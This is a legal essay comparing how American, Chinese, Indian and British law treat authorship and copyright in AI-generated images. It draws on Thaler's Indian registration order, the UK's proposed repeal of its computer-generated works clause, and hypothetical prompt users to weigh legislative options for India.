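The best-known American claimant is Jason Allen, whose picture "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen made it with the image generator Midjourney and said he had entered at least 624 prompts. The US Copyright Office refused to register it in September 2023 because he would not exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim. A year later he sued the office in a federal court in Colorado (*Allen v. Perlmutter*). Allen claims to be the human author himself, so his suit, unlike Thaler's, raises the question of whether a person who uses an AI tool can be the author of what it generates.

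The office set out its general position in a January 2025 report. It concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over present systems to make them authors, because a prompt conveys an idea and the system determines how that idea is expressed. In the office's view, entering more prompts does not change this, because the user gets more results to choose from but no more control over any one of them. The office does accept that people can be authors of what they arrange or alter afterwards, and of their own work where it remains visible in the output. That last point is more favourable to Sahni than the decision he received in 2023, because much of his photograph survives in "Suryast".

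The Beijing Internet Court decided *Li v. Liu* in November 2023. Li had generated a picture of a young woman with the program Stable Diffusion, and Liu used it online without permission. The court held that the picture was original and that Li was its author. According to Chawla, the court treated the software as a tool and found that Li had made an "intellectual investment" by selecting and arranging the inputs. Chawla notes that Sahni had made a similar argument in the United States without success.

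Later Chinese decisions have protected only some AI-generated images. In 2025 a court in Changshu protected a picture of a heart-shaped installation because the user had revised the prompts and edited the result in Photoshop. But a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the claimant could not show how the prompts had led to those particular images. The courts considered what the user did and whether the user could prove it, and an Indian court would have to make a similar inquiry under clause (vi).

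### Two users of one image generator

The Registrar's order does not discuss commercial generators, but its reasoning can be applied to them. Suppose Meera types "a lighthouse in a storm, watercolour" into one and keeps the first picture. Arjun starts with the same prompt but uploads his own rough sketch and makes hundreds of revisions over several weeks. He moves the lighthouse, darkens the sea, marks the areas he wants redrawn and rejects most of the results.

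Three paragraphs of the Indian Copyright Office's order matter most. Paragraph 98 requires a connection with the particular work beyond owning or designing the system. Paragraph 107 lists the acts that together made Thaler the cause of his picture. Paragraph 127 sets a stricter standard, which includes both creative control and "proximate and material arrangements" for making the work.

Thaler performed every act in paragraph 107. With a commercial generator, the acts fall to different people:

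| Thaler's act | Meera | Arjun | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created the system | No | No | Yes |
| Configured its operation | No | Partly, through settings | Yes, for all users |
| Supplied pictures | No | A sketch | Training pictures |
| Chose the words | One line | Hundreds of instructions | Training text |
| Linked words with pictures | No | By marking areas to redraw | In training |
| Started the process for this picture | Yes | Yes | No |

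The developer has the most entries in its column for Meera's picture but the weakest claim to it. Nearly everything it did was general preparation that serves millions of pictures equally, and under paragraph 98 such preparation alone does not make someone an author. The developer did not know that Meera wanted a lighthouse. Some generators expand a short prompt into a fuller description before producing an image. This reduces Meera's share of the result but does not connect anyone at the company with her picture.

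The author is therefore either Meera or nobody. She is the only person who did anything to bring about this picture, and in paragraph 108 the Registrar says that the question is about "the initiator of the work", which would make her the author. Paragraph 127 supports the opposite conclusion. Her typing was certainly proximate, but it is hard to call a single line a material arrangement, and she had almost no control over the composition. The Registrar also warns there against settling for a human found somewhere in the causal history.

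Meera's argument is slightly stronger. Under paragraph 105, creative control is only an aid to applying the statutory words, and without Meera the picture would not exist. But she may gain very little from winning. The safer of the Registrar's two grounds for originality depends on a person who supplies and curates inputs and configures the process, and she did almost none of this. A court could find that she is the author but that the picture is not original enough for copyright, in which case anyone could copy it, just as if it had no author.

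Arjun's case is much easier. His sketch, corrections and rejections all relate to this one picture, so he meets paragraph 98, and he exercised the control that paragraph 127 describes. He did not build the system, but it would be odd to require that, since no one expects a photographer to build a camera. He might not need clause (vi), because if his instructions fixed enough of the composition, he could claim to be the artist under clause (iii), with the generator as his tool. Either way, the developer has no better claim to his picture than to Meera's.

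The number of revisions alone is a poor guide to control. If Arjun had pressed the button 300 times without changing his words and kept the picture he liked best, American officials would not count that as control, because he would have chosen the picture without shaping it. The Registrar's order leaves the point open, because the acts listed in paragraph 107 do not include selecting from the results. Arjun would be wise to keep his sketch and a log of his instructions, since without them his finished picture might be impossible to tell apart from Meera's.

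Sahni resembles Arjun more than Meera, even though he made only three choices. His photograph supplied much of the layout of "Suryast", he picked the painting, and he ran the program. Under the Registrar's approach, he could probably have registered the picture in his own name without listing RAGHAV. Kumar is harder to place because Justice Gedela's order records that he wrote the lyrics and used Suno to compose the music, but not what he asked Suno for or how many versions he went through.

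## The British clause on computer-generated works and proposals to change the law

The Registrar held that only Parliament can extend authorship to an autonomous AI system. Britain's Parliament addressed a version of this problem in 1988, six years before India's did, by making a rule for works with no human author. The British government now proposes to repeal it.

### The Act of 1988

Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literature, drama, music and art that a computer has generated. It treats whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. The Act defines a computer-generated work as one "generated by a computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". Copyright in such a work lasts 50 years from its creation.

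Ministers wanted to encourage investment, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lord Young of Graffham, the trade and industry secretary, presented the bill as "the first copyright legislation anywhere in the world" to deal specifically with AI, and hoped that people would invest in AI systems with confidence. The clause was also meant for more ordinary material, such as weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems (programs that applied specialists' rules to a problem), which was valuable but not clearly covered by copyright.

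India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar protection, which their courts have hardly tested. The Registrar's order in Thaler's case is therefore one of the few detailed decisions on a clause of this kind, although an official rather than a court issued it.

### Comparing the two clauses

| Point | Britain | India |
|---|---|---|
| Works covered | Literary, dramatic, musical and artistic | The same |
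| "Computer-generated" | Defined as having no human author | Not defined |
| Words that confer authorship | The author "shall be taken to be" | "Author" means |
| Who qualifies | The person who undertakes the necessary arrangements | The person who causes the work to be created |
| Length of protection | 50 years from creation | 60 years after the author's death |
| Moral rights | None in computer-generated works | No exception for computer-generated works |

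The word "arrangements" suggests an organiser. The British Act defines the producer of a film in almost the same words, so the comparison between film producers and people who run AI systems has a basis in its text. India's Parliament used the phrase "initiative and responsibility" for a producer but not in clause (vi), so in India the comparison is only an inference.

The two tests could produce different authors. Suppose a museum pays for the computers and staff for an exhibition of generated pictures, and an engineer there picks the training photographs and starts each run. The museum has a good claim to have made the necessary arrangements, but the engineer has a better claim to have caused any particular picture.

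The Registrar narrowed this difference, apparently without noticing, by asking for "proximate and material arrangements" in paragraph 127 of the order. The order does not cite the British Act, and its test is stricter, because the Act requires only that the arrangements be necessary, while the Registrar also asked for creative control. The museum might therefore pass the British test but fail the Registrar's. Thaler also claimed to own the picture as the person "through whose arrangements" it came into existence, which in Britain would have been close to admitting that he was its author.

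The British wording also addresses Thaler's complaint about undeserved credit more directly than the Indian clause does. "Shall be taken to be" signals a legal fiction, in which the law treats someone as the author while accepting that no human composed the work. The absence of moral rights fits this approach, because a person who expressed nothing in a picture has no personal connection with it to protect. The Indian clause can be read the same way, but a court has to infer that reading.

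Indian law can protect a computer-generated work for much longer than British law. If a woman of 30 causes a computer to generate a poster and dies at 80, the poster is protected for about 110 years in India and 50 in Britain. An Indian film is protected for 60 years from publication, so the poster's copyright could outlast that of a film made by hundreds of people. Unlike the Indian term, the British term can also be applied when the author is a company.

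### Nova v. Mazooma

The main British decision on Section 9(3) is *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006). Nova made a coin-operated arcade pool game called Pocket Money and sued the makers of two rival games. It claimed copyright in the individual images shown on screen during play. The program assembled each image from stored pictures of the table, balls and cue, in positions that depended on what the player did.

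Mr Justice Kitchin held that, so far as the images were computer-generated, their author was Nova's designer, who had devised the game's look and rules and written the program. The player had contributed no artistic skill and made none of the arrangements for creating the images. Nova still lost because its rivals had taken only general ideas. The Court of Appeal upheld that result in 2007. Kitchin later wrote the Supreme Court judgment that rejected DABUS as an inventor.

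The decision helps those who argue, as Thaler's opponents do, that building a system can count as arranging its output. But it is doubtful that the work in that case lacked a human author. The designer had chosen how every ball and cue would look, so a court could have found that he was the author under the ordinary rules.

*Nova* is also a poor guide to image generators. The UK Government thinks the author of a general-purpose AI's output will usually be the person who typed the prompt, rather than the AI's designer. That view is compatible with *Nova*, because someone playing a pool video game only moves things the designer has already drawn, while someone who asks an image generator for a lighthouse decides what the picture will show. But no British court has yet confirmed the government's view, and a developer could cite *Nova* against it.

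### Originality with no human author

Section 9(3) applies only to original works. In 1988, British judges considered a work original if its author had used enough skill and labour and had not copied it. European Union law has since led British courts to apply a stricter test. In *THJ v. Sheridan* (2023), a dispute over charts in options-trading software, the Court of Appeal confirmed that a work must be its author's own intellectual creation, reflecting creative choices and a "personal touch".

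A work with no human author seems to fail the originality test, because nobody made creative choices that shaped it. If a person did make such choices, the work has a human author and falls outside the clause. Some people have concluded that the clause can never apply. The UK Government thinks a court would be unlikely to agree, because Parliament plainly meant the clause to have some effect, but it concedes that nobody knows what an original, wholly machine-made work would be.

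The problem is less severe in India because Parliament left "computer-generated" undefined. The Registrar could therefore find that Thaler's photographs, words and configuration contributed to the picture's originality and still name him as author under clause (vi). If the Indian Act had used the British definition, the same contributions might have taken the picture outside the clause. But the missing definition also causes much of the uncertainty in Thaler's appeal.

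### The proposal to repeal the British clause

The British government asked the public about the clause in a wider consultation on AI and copyright, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The options were to leave the clause unchanged, clarify it or remove it. The government preferred to remove it unless people provided evidence that the protection was beneficial.

The government's economic argument is that copyright exists to encourage work that people would not otherwise produce. Generating text and pictures was difficult and expensive in the 1980s, but an extra image now costs almost nothing, so it is doubtful that anyone needs decades of exclusive rights as a reward. A separate right in databases now covers much of the weather data that the clause was meant to protect. The government adds that the United States and China have no such clause, yet attract more AI investment than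 Britain. China is a weak example, since its courts have protected some AI-generated images under ordinary copyright law.

The consultation drew 11,520 responses, but fewer than half of them dealt with computer-generated works. Of those who answered in the online survey, 78% opposed keeping the protection. Most responses to the consultation came from the creative industries, and many were adapted from template letters, so the figure is weak evidence of public opinion. The fact that few AI companies defended the clause is better evidence. OpenAI said that repeal would not affect it because it claims no copyright in what its systems generate.

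Many respondents believed that repeal would spare human artists from competing with machines. It might increase that competition for some artists, because a magazine that can use a generated illustration without paying or asking anyone has less reason to commission one. Other buyers, such as a company that wants a mascot, would have a new reason to hire an illustrator because they need to stop rivals from copying the work.

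The best evidence against repeal came from a question about how it would affect respondents' own organisations. Only 34% answered, but 41% of those expected a negative effect. In their written comments, they most often predicted confusion and suggested reforming the clause instead. The government gave this evidence little weight, probably because hardly anyone showed that they relied on the protection.

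Some AI output would still be protected after repeal. Works that a person creates with AI as a tool would keep ordinary copyright. British law also protects sound recordings and films without requiring human creativity, so a recording of birdsong gets much the same protection as a recording of a band. AI-generated songs and videos would keep that protection, so the change would mainly affect text and still images.

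In March 2026 the government concluded that it would keep monitoring the clause but that, without evidence of its value, Parliament should remove it. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, describes the clause as under review, with a preference for removal. Mondaq found no firm commitment to removal, and in July the law firm Mishcon de Reya still called it "potential".

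Progress since then has been slow. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the parliamentary committee on culture and media, asked a minister which department was now responsible for AI and copyright. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), contained six questions on matters such as licensing, labelling and digital replicas of performers, but none on computer-generated works. Section 9(3) is still law, and repealing it does not appear to be a priority.

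### What Indian governments and committees have said

India's policy has moved back and forth. In July 2021 a parliamentary committee recommended a separate category of rights for AI and AI-related inventions, and asked the government to review the Copyright and Patents Acts. It left the government to define the new rights.

The government rejected the idea. In the reply of 9 February 2024 that Thaler later cited to the Registrar, the junior commerce minister said there was no need for separate rights and no plan to amend the law for AI-generated content.

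To give this reply legal weight, Thaler cited *K.P. Varghese v. Income Tax Officer* (1981), in which the Supreme Court applied *contemporanea expositio*, the principle that a court may give weight to how officials understood a statute around the time it was passed. He also relied on a Delhi High Court patent case involving Microsoft to show that judges consult legislative history and executive statements in intellectual property disputes.

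The Indian Copyright Office replied that such statements can help resolve an ambiguity but cannot override clear words. The Registrar read the minister's reply and clause (vi) as consistent, because existing law protects AI-generated works by giving them a human or corporate author. This is the more natural reading, though the clause seems less clear than the Office suggested, since the order contains dozens of paragraphs interpreting it.

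A simpler answer would have been that the minister spoke 30 years after Parliament added clause (vi), far too late to show how officials understood it at the time. The reply is not good evidence of a settled view in government either, because 14 months later the same ministry appointed a committee to examine whether the law was adequate.

That committee began work on 28 April 2025 under Himani Pande, a senior official in the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade. Its eight members include lawyers, academics and industry representatives. Its first working paper, published in December 2025, covered the use of protected works to train AI. The European Commission's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) summarises the committee's proposal as "One Nation, One License, One Payment", and reports that the committee rejected free use of works for training.

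Pande announced that a second paper would cover the "copyrightability of AI generated content, and its authorship", according to Rediff's *AI Copyright*. A news report carried by LexisNexis said the paper was expected in about two months, and that the government was expected to introduce an amendment to the Copyright Act after that. Bar and Bench's *India’s generative AI moment*, a column on the first paper, argued that any future legislation should begin with the definition of authorship.

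According to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026), the committee's second paper was still not ready in early October. By then the Registrar had already decided Thaler's application without it, and Justice Kaurav may have to decide the appeal without it too. A High Court judgment would give the committee something definite to endorse or reverse, but it would come from a case in which one person did everything. The committee can also consider ordinary users, developers and artists, none of whom is a party to the appeal.

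### What Parliament could change

India's Parliament has at least five options. They would treat Thaler's picture differently from the two hypothetical lighthouse pictures described earlier, the one Meera made with a one-line prompt and the one Arjun developed from his own sketch over several weeks.

| Option | Thaler's picture | Meera's lighthouse | Arjun's lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep clause (vi) | Protected, on the Registrar's findings | Uncertain | Protected |
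| Define it more closely | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Protected |
| Repeal it | Probably in the public domain | In the public domain | Protected |
| Create a ten-year right | Protected from 2012 to 2022 | Protected for ten years | Full copyright |
| Recognise AI authors | Protected, if the law names an owner | Protected, if the law names an owner | Protected, probably with Arjun as author |

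Keeping the clause requires no action from Parliament and suits people who build and run their own systems, as Thaler does. Everyone else would have to wait for the courts to rule. The uncertainty favours whoever can afford a lawsuit. A large company could threaten to sue a small publisher over a picture like Meera's, and the publisher might pay because it could not predict the result.

A more precise definition would reduce that risk, but Parliament would have to decide whom it wants to protect. If the definition required only that someone start the process, Meera would get the same long copyright as a painter. If it required a person to select material or direct the result, her picture would enter the public domain, while Thaler would probably keep his copyright. Copying the British definition would be a mistake because it would bring in its conflict with the originality requirement. A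 fixed term would improve the clause under any wording, because it would prevent the poster's 110-year copyright and make the clause workable for companies.

Singhal's argument about incentives supports repeal. Singhal quotes the Delhi High Court, which described copyright in a case about photocopied university course packs as a way "to stimulate activity and progress in the arts". A machine doesn't need that incentive, but the people who pay for it might, so the argument depends on whether they would stop producing pictures if they had no copyright in them. The British consultation found little sign that they would.

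The public would gain most from repeal, as anyone could reuse generated text and images. AI-generated recordings and films would stay protected in India too, since clause (v) covers them. The main practical problem is that people could lie about using AI. Meera could claim she painted the lighthouse herself, and a person who copied it would struggle to prove otherwise. Repeal would therefore work better with a duty to disclose the use of AI, which some British respondents proposed as a condition of protection. Repeal would probably not affect Thaler's appeal, because a new law does not normally remove rights in existing works unless Parliament says so.

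Some respondents in Britain suggested a compromise, a separate right lasting between two and ten years. It could work like the right in a sound recording, which protects the recording itself and requires no originality. Meera could stop a shop from printing her image on mugs, but not from generating or painting a similar lighthouse. An advertiser would have exclusive use of a picture for the length of a campaign, and anyone could use it soon afterwards. Such a right would also fit India's treaty obligations more easily than a ten-year copyright, since the treaties generally require at least 50 years of protection for authors' works.

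Another common suggestion in the consultation was that artists should share in the rights or the income when a system was trained on their work. That would be simple for DABUS if, as Thaler says, he took the training photographs himself. For a commercial generator trained on billions of works, each artist's share of one picture would be too small to calculate or pay. India's proposed licence for training would be a more practical way to compensate them.

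Recognising AI systems as authors would require the most extensive changes. The amicus curiae told the Registrar that such recognition would amount to creating a new category of legal person and would disrupt the rules on ownership, duration, licensing and enforcement. Singhal adds that Parliament would have to revise the link between Section 2(d) and Section 17, because the Act allows for non-human owners much more readily than non-human authors.

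Parliament could make those changes, but they would not settle who benefits. A machine cannot use royalties or grant a licence, so the law would have to give the copyright to the developer, the system's owner or the person who ran it. That choice raises the same difficulties as deciding who caused the work to be created. The only distinct gain would be a public record of the machine's role, which Parliament could provide just by adding one line to the registration form.
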